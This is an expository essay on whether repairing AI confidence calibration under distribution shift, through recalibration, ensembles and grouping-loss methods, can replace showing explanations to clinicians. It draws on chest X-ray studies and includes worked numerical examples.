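# Repairing calibration under distribution shift as an alternative to showing explanations

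## Confidence scores, distribution shift and the role given to explanations

Many AI models that advise people output a prediction for each case, such as "pneumonia", and a confidence score, which is the estimated probability that the prediction is correct. A doctor who sees both can rely on the model when the score is high and examine the case more closely when it is low, but only if the scores are accurate. Developers check the scores on source data, which comes from the conditions in which they built the model. People then use the model on target data, which may come from other patients, machines or years. Distribution shift is the difference between the source and target data. Under shift, confidence scores often become inaccurate with no outward sign. The two main ideas for protecting people who rely on the scores are to show an explanation next to each prediction, so that they can catch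 the model's mistakes, and to repair the scores themselves.

In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to tell the chest X-rays of Covid-19 patients from those of healthy people. All 300 training films came from one model of Fujifilm machine at a hospital in Santander, in northern Spain. The researchers measured the network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random Covid film above a random healthy one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On films from the same Fujifilm model at a second hospital, in nearby Torrelavega, the AUC was 0.098 lower than in Santander. It was 0.189 lower on films from that hospital's Carestream machine and 0.335 lower on films from its General Electric machine, which put the network at chance. The General Electric detector responds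 to X-rays linearly and the other two logarithmically, so the same chest appears in different greys and textures. A classifier of this kind still returns a probability for every film, and a doctor in Torrelavega could not tell from the probability alone that the network no longer distinguished Covid patients from healthy people on the General Electric films.

### Calibration and resolution

A classifier usually gives a probability to each possible answer, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, follow common practice in taking the probability of the predicted answer as the confidence score. The score has good calibration if stated confidence agrees with the share of correct predictions: of the cases given 80%, 80% are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error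 (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model reads 100 films at a new hospital and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Films | Correct predictions | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
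|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.14. The model is overconfident at every level, by 14 percentage points on average.

ECE depends on where the bins are drawn and is unstable on small test sets, as Roschewitz and colleagues point out. Because it is also an average over groups, a model can have a low ECE and still make very confident mistakes. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), one network had an ECE of only 0.022 on the new films, yet its average confidence on the films it got wrong was 0.833. Even a perfectly calibrated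 model is wrong on one in twenty of the cases to which it gives 95% confidence.

A more basic problem is that a score can be perfectly calibrated but useless. The model in the table is right on 67 films out of 100. Replacing all its scores with 67% would cut the ECE from 0.14 to zero, but the doctor could no longer tell which films deserve a second look. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, note that a model that returns the overall frequency of each answer for every case is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Such scores lack resolution, the ability to separate the cases a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The original scores are overconfident, but they have some resolution. A doctor with time to reread 20 films could take the 20 marked 60% and find 11 of the 33 errors, while 20 films picked at random would contain six or seven on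 average.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. In its simplest form it is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. (The full version, which Ovadia and colleagues use, compares the probabilities of all the possible answers with the true one.) Lower is better, and the score splits into three parts:

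Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the score from stating the base rate every time, here 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.2211. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's share correct and the overall 67%, which comes to 0.0196. Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, 0.0215, so lower is better. Adding reliability to uncertainty and subtracting resolution gives the model in the table a score of 0.2230, slightly worse than the 0.2211 from always stating the base rate. That constant forecast has no resolution but is perfectly calibrated, and the model's resolution is slightly too small to make up for its poor calibration. Relabelling the three groups 45%, 60% and 80% removes the calibration penalty and lowers the model's score to 0.2015. This relabelling is the simplest kind of repair, meaning any method intended to make the displayed uncertainty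 correct on target data.

Both faults occur in real hospitals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), chose the cut-off for reporting each finding there, and tested them on films from Stanford and Hanoi. At Stanford one network detected fewer than 1% of the films with edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the NIH, although it still ranked edema films above others with an AUC of 0.83. Since the scores still ranked the films well and only their scale had shifted, a new cut-off could recover much of the loss. The General Electric films in Torrelavega are a harder case because the scores no longer ranked films with Covid above those without it. If a score carries no information about the diagnosis, and half the films show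 Covid, as in that test, the correct confidence is about 50% for every film. Rescaling can achieve that, and the doctor then learns to ignore the model but still can't use it to identify which patients are ill.

### Three kinds of shift

Whether repair is easy, hard or impossible depends partly on what has changed. If x is the input (the X-ray) and y is the correct answer (pneumonia or not), the three standard kinds of shift differ in which of the probabilities linking x and y stay fixed. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and its data illustrate all three.

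Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while p(y|x), the relation between input and correct answer, stays the same. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and the NIH's were 47, so a model moved from one site to the other is applied to a much older or younger population. If patients with a given image have pneumonia equally often at both sites, a model that has learned this relation well keeps giving correct probabilities. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, regard this case as benign but warn that performance is not guaranteed for kinds of patient missing from the training data.

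Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, p(y), while each condition still looks the same, so that p(x|y) stays fixed. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% of the NIH's. By Bayes' rule, such a change multiplies the odds of pneumonia on every film by the same constant, the ratio of the new prior odds to the old, which is about 0.023 for a move from Mount Sinai to the NIH. A film with a 50% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai would have a probability of about 2% at the NIH, and 90% would become about 17%. A model that keeps its old scores will raise far too many alarms. When Zech and colleagues applied their Mount Sinai model to NIH films, the slope of its calibration plot was 0.047 instead of the ideal 1, which means the observed frequency of pneumonia hardly rose with the predicted frequency.

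Conditional shift is a change in p(y|x). Label shift also changes p(y|x), but by a known rule, so people treat it separately. At Mount Sinai, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and counted a film as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two sites were stricter. The same film could therefore be labelled as pneumonia at Mount Sinai but not at the NIH, and inspecting the image would not reveal the difference. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for a change in labelling practice other than relabelling at least some of the cases. Because the 34.2% partly reflects how Mount Sinai labelled its films, the calculation above only approximates the difference between these hospitals.

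Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, count a change of scanner as covariate shift, while Castro and colleagues give it a category of its own. Calling it covariate shift assumes that a given pattern of pixels means the same thing on both machines, which is at least doubtful if one detector is linear and the other logarithmic. The classification matters because each remedy assumes a particular kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for a change in disease frequency when the scanner has changed can badly damage calibration. The two changes can also be hard to tell apart from the model's outputs, since either may move them in the same direction.

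### What explanations are supposed to do

Explanations shown with a prediction can be feature attributions, similar examples or written reasons. Feature attributions mark the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction, usually with a heat map, or saliency map, when the input is an image. One common method, LIME, hides patches of the image in many combinations, records how the model's score changes, and fits a simple linear formula whose weights show how much each patch mattered. SHAP divides the score among the parts of the input by comparing the input with a set of background images. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal activity to highlight the regions that raised the score. Explanations by example show the nearest case that received the same prediction, or the nearest that received a different one, which helps the person see what would have changed the prediction. Written reasons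 explain the prediction in a sentence or paragraph of ordinary language. According to Chapagai and colleagues, it was still untested in late 2026 whether written reasons help anyone detect errors at a new hospital.

People want explanations for various purposes, including debugging and legal compliance, but the purpose at issue here is to help a person tell when to overrule the model. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) describe a physician who must use a radiograph, a risk score and an explanation to decide whether to order a biopsy. They value the explanation by how much it improves her decisions, regardless of whether she feels she understands the model.

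Zech and colleagues found a case that seems ideal for showing explanations. Radiology technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark left and right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Heat maps showed that a network trained to recognise the hospital had learned to detect them. Because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital, a diagnostic model could treat that hospital's token as evidence of disease, and it would then be confidently wrong wherever that association did not hold. A radiologist who saw the heat map highlighting the token would know to disregard the prediction.

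Other shortcuts are harder to spot. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one network's heat maps centred on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident and correct detections of pneumothorax, and in all 8 of its confident false alarms. The upper right lung is a plausible place to look, so the maps would have given a radiologist little basis for telling the false alarms from the correct detections. The examples are few, though, and the researchers judged the maps by eye.

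Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which adding an explanation brought no significant improvement. That average may hide the conditions in which explanations help most, and distribution shift is the obvious candidate. On source data, a doctor can already use a well-calibrated score to judge how often to expect an error, so an explanation adds little. Under shift, the score is at its least reliable (Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration worsens as shift grows), but a new scanner doesn't change what the doctor knows about anatomy. She can check an explanation against that knowledge when the score is misleading.

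### The rival proposal

If a model's confidence scores are unreliable, one could repair them. Deep ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Recalibration rescales a model's scores, usually with the help of labelled cases. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a prediction set, which is a list or interval built to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. An abstaining model leaves uncertain cases to a person. Chapagai and colleagues favor relying on confidence: "Model confidence, not saliency, should anchor deployment monitoring." However, they compared confidence with a numerical summary of the saliency heat maps and involved no radiologists, so how a reader would have used the maps remains unknown.

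A stronger claim, the artefact hypothesis, underlies the proposal. It holds that explanations help under shift only because uncertainty estimates are poor, and that good repair would remove their value. If the doctor in Torrelavega saw, next to each prediction, a confidence score that was correct for the machine that took the film, would a heat map, a similar case or a written reason still improve her decisions? That depends on whether anyone can produce such a score for a machine new to the model, what she would do with it, and whether an explanation could tell her anything the score leaves out.

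## The argument that explanations only make up for bad confidence scores

The artefact hypothesis combines five claims, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

| | Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under distribution shift, the displayed confidence is wrong. | There is nothing to repair, and any benefit from an explanation must have another cause. |
| 2 | Explanations help by exposing errors that the wrong confidence hides. | Explanations bring no benefit under shift, or bring one for some other reason. Repairing the scores is still worthwhile. |
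| 3 | Repair can make the confidence right on target data. | The hypothesis may be true in principle, but nobody can act on it, and explanations remain as a fallback. |
| 4 | People use correct confidence well. | A correct score on the screen does not guarantee good decisions, and an explanation may help people act on it. |
| 5 | An explanation carries nothing useful beyond a correct score. | Explanations keep some value even after perfect repair, and there is a case for showing both. |

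Premises 1 to 4 are mainly empirical, but premise 5 is partly mathematical. Explanations and confidence scores are both computed from the same input, so one can ask mathematically when the score makes the explanation redundant.

Premise 1 has good support, although a mild covariate shift can leave a good model's confidence intact. Premise 2 is less secure. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes a well-known case in which explanations revealed that an image classifier was relying on snow instead of the animal. In the paper's own user study, explanations for low-confidence predictions gave the same kind of sensible-looking reasons as those for high-confidence ones, so they gave people little warning. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages from photographs of faces with a model's help, and faulty explanations did not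 significantly lower their trust in its predictions. When asked whether the explanations were reasonable and easy to understand, they rated random ones 4.71 out of 7 and good ones 5.37.

Shift can also damage the explanation itself. Some explanations, such as LIME's linear formula, act as simplified copies of the model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that such a copy can match the original closely on source data and still become inaccurate after a modest shift that doesn't harm the original. In the proof, the shift makes a rare kind of input, on which the copy is inaccurate, more common. Suppose the copy's extra loss on those inputs is 0.5, and its overall loss on source data is within 0.01 of the original's. If 22% of the new cases are of the rare kind and the rest come from the source data, the copy's extra loss is at least 0.1. The theorem shows that harmful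 shifts exist, but not how often they occur.

### Measuring what an explanation is worth

Testing premise 5 requires a measure of how much an explanation improves decisions. Guo and colleagues build one from decision theory. They start with a decision task, which consists of the actions open to the person, the possible states of the world, a utility for each combination of action and state, and the prior probability of each state. In their biopsy example, the state is whether the patient has the disease. Ordering a biopsy has a utility of 1 if she has it and 0 if she doesn't, and not ordering one has a fixed utility between 0 and 1. If that fixed utility is 0.5, the physician should order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

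Whatever the physician sees before deciding is a signal, V. The rational benchmark R(V) is the average utility of an ideal agent who sees V, knows how often each signal occurs with each state, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the best action:

R(V) = average over v of [ max over actions a of E( utility of a | V = v ) ]

Nobody who sees only V can do better on average. With no signal, the ideal agent takes the single action that is best under the prior and scores R(∅).

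Guo and colleagues then define three values. The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), where X is the features of the case, such as the radiograph. It is the most anyone could gain by telling the cases apart, and it is the same for every explanation method. If it is close to zero, no explanation can be expected to help. The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(A), where A is the decision people make without the explanation. The ideal agent receives the human decisions as a signal, so the difference counts only information people have not already used. The behavioural value is the change in people's actual performance when an experimenter gives them the explanation, and it can be negative.

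The researchers estimated the first two values on chest radiographs from the MIMIC collections. The state was heart dysfunction, as indicated by two blood tests. They had to group similar images first, because with only one outcome per image the ideal agent would seem to be always right. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any signal. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, although the "human" decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports. The team then gave the ideal agent each explanation without the radiograph. Similar cases had more value than LIME or SHAP maps, but all of them had far less value than the radiograph, and none added much to the human decisions.

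### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

Proposition 1 in the same paper concerns an agent who has the input X and the model's prediction Ŷ, and then receives an explanation Z computed from them:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation Z adds no value for an agent who already has X and Ŷ. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which says that if someone can produce one signal by processing another, without any further knowledge of the state, then the processed signal is never more valuable than the original, whatever the decision task. The agent can compute Z herself from X and Ŷ, so receiving it cannot improve her decisions. It cannot make them worse either, because she can ignore it. The two benchmarks are therefore equal.

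This does not prove premise 5, because the reasoning applies to more than explanations. A prediction is also computed from the input, and Guo and colleagues note as a corollary that an ideal agent with the full input gains nothing from seeing the prediction. The same reasoning applies to a confidence score. An agent who could extract everything from an X-ray would need neither a heat map nor a score, so the proposition gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

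It also assumes knowledge and computing power that people lack. The ideal agent knows exactly how inputs and states are related in the data at hand. Under shift, she would need to know this about the target data, and the doctor and the developer don't. Guo and colleagues describe several ways real people fall short of this ideal. A misinformed agent takes in only a noisy version of the input, like a reader who overlooks a faint line on a film, and can benefit if the explanation is easier to interpret than the input. A misoptimising agent has correct beliefs but chooses partly at random, perhaps for lack of time, and an explanation can help her judge whether the model is right. An uninformed agent doesn't know how features, predictions and states are related, so she has no basis for judging an explanation. She would benefit only if it contained direct information about the state, such as a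 confidence score giving the probability that the prediction is correct.

A more informative comparison therefore starts from what the person can actually use. If c is the displayed confidence, shown with the prediction, the value of an explanation Z given c is

R(c and Z) − R(c)

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of the same form to measure what a new signal adds to the decisions someone already makes. To test the artefact hypothesis, one can compute the difference with the original score and again with the repaired one. If the hypothesis is right, the difference should be positive with the original score and near zero with the repaired one.

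R applies to an informed reader, who knows how often each stated confidence level is right on target data. If a model's "90%" is right 70% of the time, she treats it as 70%. For a face-value reader, who believes the 90%, R is replaced by the results she gets from acting on the score as stated.

### A worked example

Suppose an image classifier meets 1,000 shifted cases and states 90% confidence on all of them. On 500 it uses the object in the picture and is right 90% of the time. On the other 500 it uses the background and is right 50% of the time. A person working alone is right on 75% of each group, and for every picture she either accepts the model's answer or gives her own. (If there are only two possible answers, and her errors are independent of the model's, no cleverer way of combining the two would do better.)

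The face-value reader compares the model's 90% confidence with her own 75% accuracy and always accepts the model's answer. She is right on 450 cases in the first group and 250 in the second, or 70% overall. The informed reader knows that the model is right only 70% of the time, so she relies on her own judgement and is right 75% of the time.

If an explanation correctly shows whether the model used the object or the background, either reader can accept the model's answer on the first 500 cases and overrule it on the rest, which gives 450 + 375 = 825 correct answers, or 82.5%. A developer could achieve the same result without an explanation by replacing the constant 90% confidence score with 90% for the first group and 50% for the second.

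| Displayed confidence | Face-value reader, no explanation | Informed reader, no explanation | Either reader, with explanation | Value of explanation, face-value reader | Value of explanation, informed reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: always 90% | 70% | 75% | 82.5% | 12.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Recalibrated on average: always 70% | 75% | 75% | 82.5% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Separating: 90% or 50% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 0 | 0 |

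The table assumes that the face-value reader stops believing the 90% once she sees that the model used the background. A reader who believed the 90% regardless would ignore the explanation and stay at 70%.

For the reader who takes the confidence score at face value, 5 of the 12.5 points come from poor calibration, and restating the confidence as 70% removes them. The other 7.5 come from poor resolution, which a constant 70% does not improve. The artefact hypothesis is therefore true in this example only if repairing the score includes improving both calibration and resolution. An experimenter who only recalibrated the model would find that the explanation still added 7.5 points, and might wrongly conclude that it contained information no confidence score could convey.

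These values depend on the person's own accuracy. If she were right on fewer than 50% of cases, she should always accept the model's answer, and if she were right on more than 90%, she should never accept it. In both situations the explanation is worthless to an informed reader. Its value to her peaks at 10 points when she is right on 70% of cases, which is also the model's average accuracy.

The explanation must also be accurate. If it identified the object or the background correctly only 80% of the time, the model would be right on 82% of the cases marked "object" and 58% of those marked "background". The informed reader would then be right 78.5% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points instead of 7.5. Below 62.5% accuracy, the explanation would not help her, because she would do better alone even on the cases marked "object".

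A random explanation still helps the face-value reader if she trusts it. She accepts the model's answer on a random half of the cases, where it is right 70% of the time, and uses her own judgement on the other half, where she is right 75% of the time. Her overall accuracy rises from 70% to 72.5%. The explanation contains no information and helps only by making her overrule an overconfident model more often, which makes this a clear case of the artefact hypothesis. After average recalibration, the same explanation would lower her accuracy from 75% to 72.5%. In one user study that Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed, heat maps that marked words at random raised accuracy by about 7 points. An experiment under shift therefore needs a random explanation as a control, to test whether a gain over the unrepaired score comes simply from people trusting the model less.

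### What calibration does for each reader

The difference between the two readers has a precise counterpart in recent theory, called swap regret. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision maker who, like the face-value reader, treats each stated probability as true and takes the best action on that assumption. Her swap regret is the most she could have gained by following a rule of the form "whenever I chose this action, choose that one instead". In the example, the rule "whenever I would accept the model's answer, give my own" gains 5 points. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if this reader has no swap regret in any decision task.

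According to *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025), swap regret equals the improvement in payoff from calibrating the predictor, which is the difference in payoff between the informed reader and the face-value reader. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), Hu and Wu used swap regret to define a measure of calibration error called calibration decision loss. It is the largest swap regret that miscalibration can cause in any task with payoffs between 0 and 1. A developer who doesn't know how people will use a score can therefore use this measure to bound the harm to those who take the score at face value.

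That harm is harder to measure. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that if readers respond to the exact score, no measure can both bound the harm for every task and come out close to zero on large samples from a calibrated model. When almost every case has its own score, such as 71.32%, one can find the right action for each score in hindsight, so even a perfectly calibrated model seems to have caused regret. The researchers propose having readers round the score before acting on it. Many cases then share each rounded score, and a developer can check how often the model is right at that level.

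An informed reader gains nothing from recalibration that keeps different scores distinct. Changing every 90% to 70% and every 80% to 60% only relabels groups she could already tell apart. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove a version of this for yes-or-no decisions. If the true frequency never falls as the score rises, a decision maker can reach the same decisions by recalibrating the score or by moving the threshold at which she acts. Finding the right threshold is as demanding as recalibrating, however, because it also requires an estimate of how often each score is right. A doctor at a new hospital can be an informed reader only if someone has checked the model's predictions there or she has learned from experience how often it errs.

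Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that rescaling scores without reversing the order of any two makes no new threshold rule possible and changes the AUC only through ties. Such rescaling can do harm if it merges distinct scores. This kind of recalibration can bring the face-value reader up to the informed reader's level, but it cannot take either reader beyond it.

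### The error left inside a calibrated score

Researchers call the remaining error "grouping loss". Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, illustrate it with a calibrated classifier that gives some patients a 60% probability of cancer. Exactly 60% of them have cancer, but the group could be half patients who all have it and half patients of whom only 20% do, so the score would be wrong for everyone. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same idea to language models, whose calibration error can be zero because overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out.

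For the Brier score, grouping loss is the average variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same stated score. If S is the stated score, C the share correct among cases with that score, and Q the true probability of being correct given the full input, then

Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

The first term is the calibration loss, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is the uncertainty that remains even with full use of the input. In the worked example, S is 0.9, C is 0.7 and Q is either 0.9 or 0.5. If the cases within each group are alike, the calibration and grouping losses are 0.04 each and the remaining uncertainty is 0.17, for a total of 0.25. Average recalibration reduces the total to 0.21, and separating the groups reduces it to 0.17. Grouping loss is thus the resolution that the input would allow but the confidence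 score lacks.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that perfect recalibration, or any one-to-one rescaling, leaves grouping loss unchanged. To estimate the size of this loss in practice without observing Q, they sorted cases by stated confidence and used a decision tree to divide the cases at each level into regions according to the network's internal features. They then compared the share correct in each region on held-out cases. This method misses differences within regions, so it gives a lower bound on the loss.

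They applied it to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in the form of paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, had an accuracy of 82.1% and a grouping loss of about 0.002 on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-R, its accuracy was 29.0%, its calibration loss 0.017 and its grouping loss at least 0.036. Recalibration on labelled ImageNet-R images reduced the calibration loss to zero, but the estimated grouping loss was still 0.039, almost the same as in the invented example. The researchers found the same pattern in a language model that sorted questions by topic. They found no grouping loss on the topics in its training data and at least 0.015 on new ones, both before and after recalibration.

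Shift therefore seems to create the kind of error that simple recalibration does not fix, and one consistent change may be worse than a mixture of changes. When the researchers added artificial snow to every photograph, ConvNeXt Tiny's estimated grouping loss was 0.021, compared with 0.008 when each photograph had one of 19 kinds of corruption chosen at random. They suspect that the errors from different corruptions partly cancel out. If so, a hospital that replaces one scanner with another may be closer to the snow case.

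How much grouping loss matters depends on the decision. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) split the total loss from using a model's score into a part due to calibration and a part due to grouping, which are 5 and 7.5 points in the worked example. The part due to grouping can be largest when the calibrated score is close to the point at which the reader would change her decision. There it can be as much as half the square root of the grouping loss. For a grouping loss of 0.04 that is 0.1, or the 10 points that the explanation is worth when the person and the model are equally accurate. If the reader would make the same decision throughout the range of true probabilities, the part due to grouping is zero, and an explanation that revealed the groups would not help.

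The separating score in the example is also an instance of a general method, Perez-Lebel and colleagues' grouping-loss-adaptive recalibration (GLAR). GLAR divides the inputs into regions and replaces each score with the share of correct answers among cases with the same score in the same region. If the regions are "object" and "background", the new scores are 90% and 50%. Any explanation that sorts cases into groups could supply the regions, so a developer with enough labelled cases can build the explanation's information into the score.

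The researchers compared nine ways of adjusting a trained model on hate-speech detection, using six models and 14 datasets. Isotonic regression, a simple recalibration method that fits a rising step curve to the scores, improved decisions more than the newer recalibration methods did. Retraining the last layer of the network, or training a second model on its inputs and outputs, improved decisions further. GLAR improved decisions less than these methods but took less computing time. One of the second models took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Standard measures of calibration error, such as ECE, hardly predicted how much recalibration would help, because a badly calibrated score can still fall on the right side of the decision threshold.

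These results make premise 5 more precise. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that grouping loss is zero exactly when the calibrated score equals the true probability given the full input. Such a score is "sufficient" in the statistical sense, a property that *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) examines in detail. An explanation computed from the input and prediction then adds no information beyond the score about whether the model is right.

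An explanation may still help the reader judge whether she is right. Suppose the model is correct on 80% of all cases and reports 80% confidence, while the reader is right on 95% of one half and 55% of the other but cannot tell the halves apart. She should always accept the model's answer, which gives 80% accuracy. An explanation that revealed which half a case belonged to would raise her accuracy to 87.5%, even though the model's confidence was already perfectly calibrated. A developer could also put this information into a score, but the score would have to account for the reader's accuracy as well as the model's.

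Grouping loss does not show that explanations work, either. It is information missing from the score, and *Beyond calibration* found it with a decision tree and labelled target cases, without using any explanations. A heat map might fail to reveal it, as the maps in Zhang and colleagues' pneumothorax study did. The advantage of an explanation is that a reader may need no labelled cases to interpret it. She can know in advance that a background is poor evidence for what an object is, but to build the same warning into a score, a developer must first use labelled target data to find out how often the model is right when it relies on the background.

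## Deep ensembles and recalibration

Premise 3 of the artefact hypothesis is that repair can make the displayed confidence match the model's accuracy on target data. Developers usually attempt this either by training several networks and averaging their outputs, which changes the predictions as well as the confidence, or by keeping one network and rescaling its scores. Rescaling requires evidence about how often the model is right, but a developer preparing a model for a new hospital rarely has labelled images from there. Much of the research therefore concerns substitutes for labelled target data.

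### How averaging lowers confidence

To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains several networks (the members) with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The developer runs each case through all the members and averages the probabilities they give to each possible answer. The answer with the highest average becomes the prediction, and that average is the confidence score. The members usually agree on familiar inputs, because the training data pushed them all towards the right answer, but their answers can diverge on unfamiliar inputs, where the data had no such effect.

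The table gives three members' probabilities of pneumonia for three films.

| Film | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| B | 95% | 90% | 25% | 70% | 0.36 |
| C | 97% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.001 |

On film B, two members predict pneumonia with 95% and 90% confidence, and the third predicts no pneumonia with 75% confidence. The members' average confidence is 87%, but the ensemble's is only 70%. An ensemble's confidence equals its members' average confidence when they all predict the same answer, and is lower when they don't.

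The last column uses a standard measure of disagreement, which Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, examine:

disagreement = entropy of the average − average entropy of the members

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible answers. With two answers, it is 0 bits when one is certain and 1 bit when both are equally likely. The ensemble gives films A and B the same 70% confidence, but its members all make uncertain predictions for film A and confident, conflicting predictions for film B. Film B is more likely to differ from the training data, but a doctor who sees only the 70% cannot tell the two cases apart.

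Suppose film C shows healthy lungs and one hospital's metal token. All three members of the ensemble train on the same images, so they could all learn to treat that token as a sign of pneumonia. They would then agree on the wrong diagnosis, and the ensemble would be as overconfident as any one of them.

Researchers disagree about how often ensemble members share a shortcut. According to *Shifts* (2021), which introduced a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, ensembles are robust partly because their members pick up different spurious correlations, which cancel out to some degree. Wimmer and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, which they sorted into three classes and coloured by class, so that a network could rely on colour instead of shape. They then tested ensembles of three networks on uncoloured zeros, a digit the networks had never seen. When colour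 had matched class in nearly all training images, the members gave confident but contradictory answers on most of the zeros, so their disagreement exposed the problem. A subtler shortcut, a single coloured pixel, produced less disagreement, and when that pixel was present in every training image, the members eventually began to agree again.

The shortcut in that experiment was missing from the test images, whereas the token on film C is present and misleading, which is worse because ensembles protect less well against it. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) analyses an ensemble of two models, one that relies on a spurious feature, such as the background, and one that does not. If the feature is missing from the target data, the first model contributes nothing and the second determines the answer. If the feature points to the wrong answer,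 the first model shifts the ensemble towards that answer, and the ensemble's accuracy is between those of the two models.

### Temperature scaling

The most common way to rescale a single network's confidence is temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score z for each answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number, the temperature T, before the conversion:

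probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With two possible answers, the confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the gap between their raw scores and T is the temperature. At T = 1, a gap of 3 gives 95% confidence and a gap of 1 gives 73%. At T = 2, these become 82% and 62%. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident without changing its predictions. It also keeps all cases in the same order of confidence when there are two answers, although with more answers the order of a few cases can change.

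Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, which limits what it can correct. When there are only two possible answers, no temperature can bring confidence in the predicted answer below 50%. In the earlier example of 100 films, the predictions marked 60% were right only 45% of the time, so temperature scaling could not have lowered their confidence enough.

Developers normally choose the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer), on labelled source cases that they kept out of training. For example, suppose a model chooses between two answers, with a gap of 3 between their logits on every case, and is right on 90% of source cases. The best temperature is 1.37, which lowers the confidence from 95% to 90%. If the model is right on only 70% of target cases, the best temperature there is 3.54. A hospital that keeps the source temperature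 will see a confidence of 90% next to predictions that are right 70% of the time.

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, identify a main reason why source recalibration fails. The fitted temperature depends on the ratio of wrong to right predictions in the calibration data, and that ratio usually rises under shift. They tested this by varying the ratio for a network trained on ImageNet. Calibration on ordinary test images was good when the ratio was near its natural value of 0.27 and worsened as they moved away from it.

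### The 2019 benchmark

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published the first large comparison of these methods under shift. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths to the test images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over all corrupted versions. Dropout, in the third row, runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results.

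| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling on source data | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

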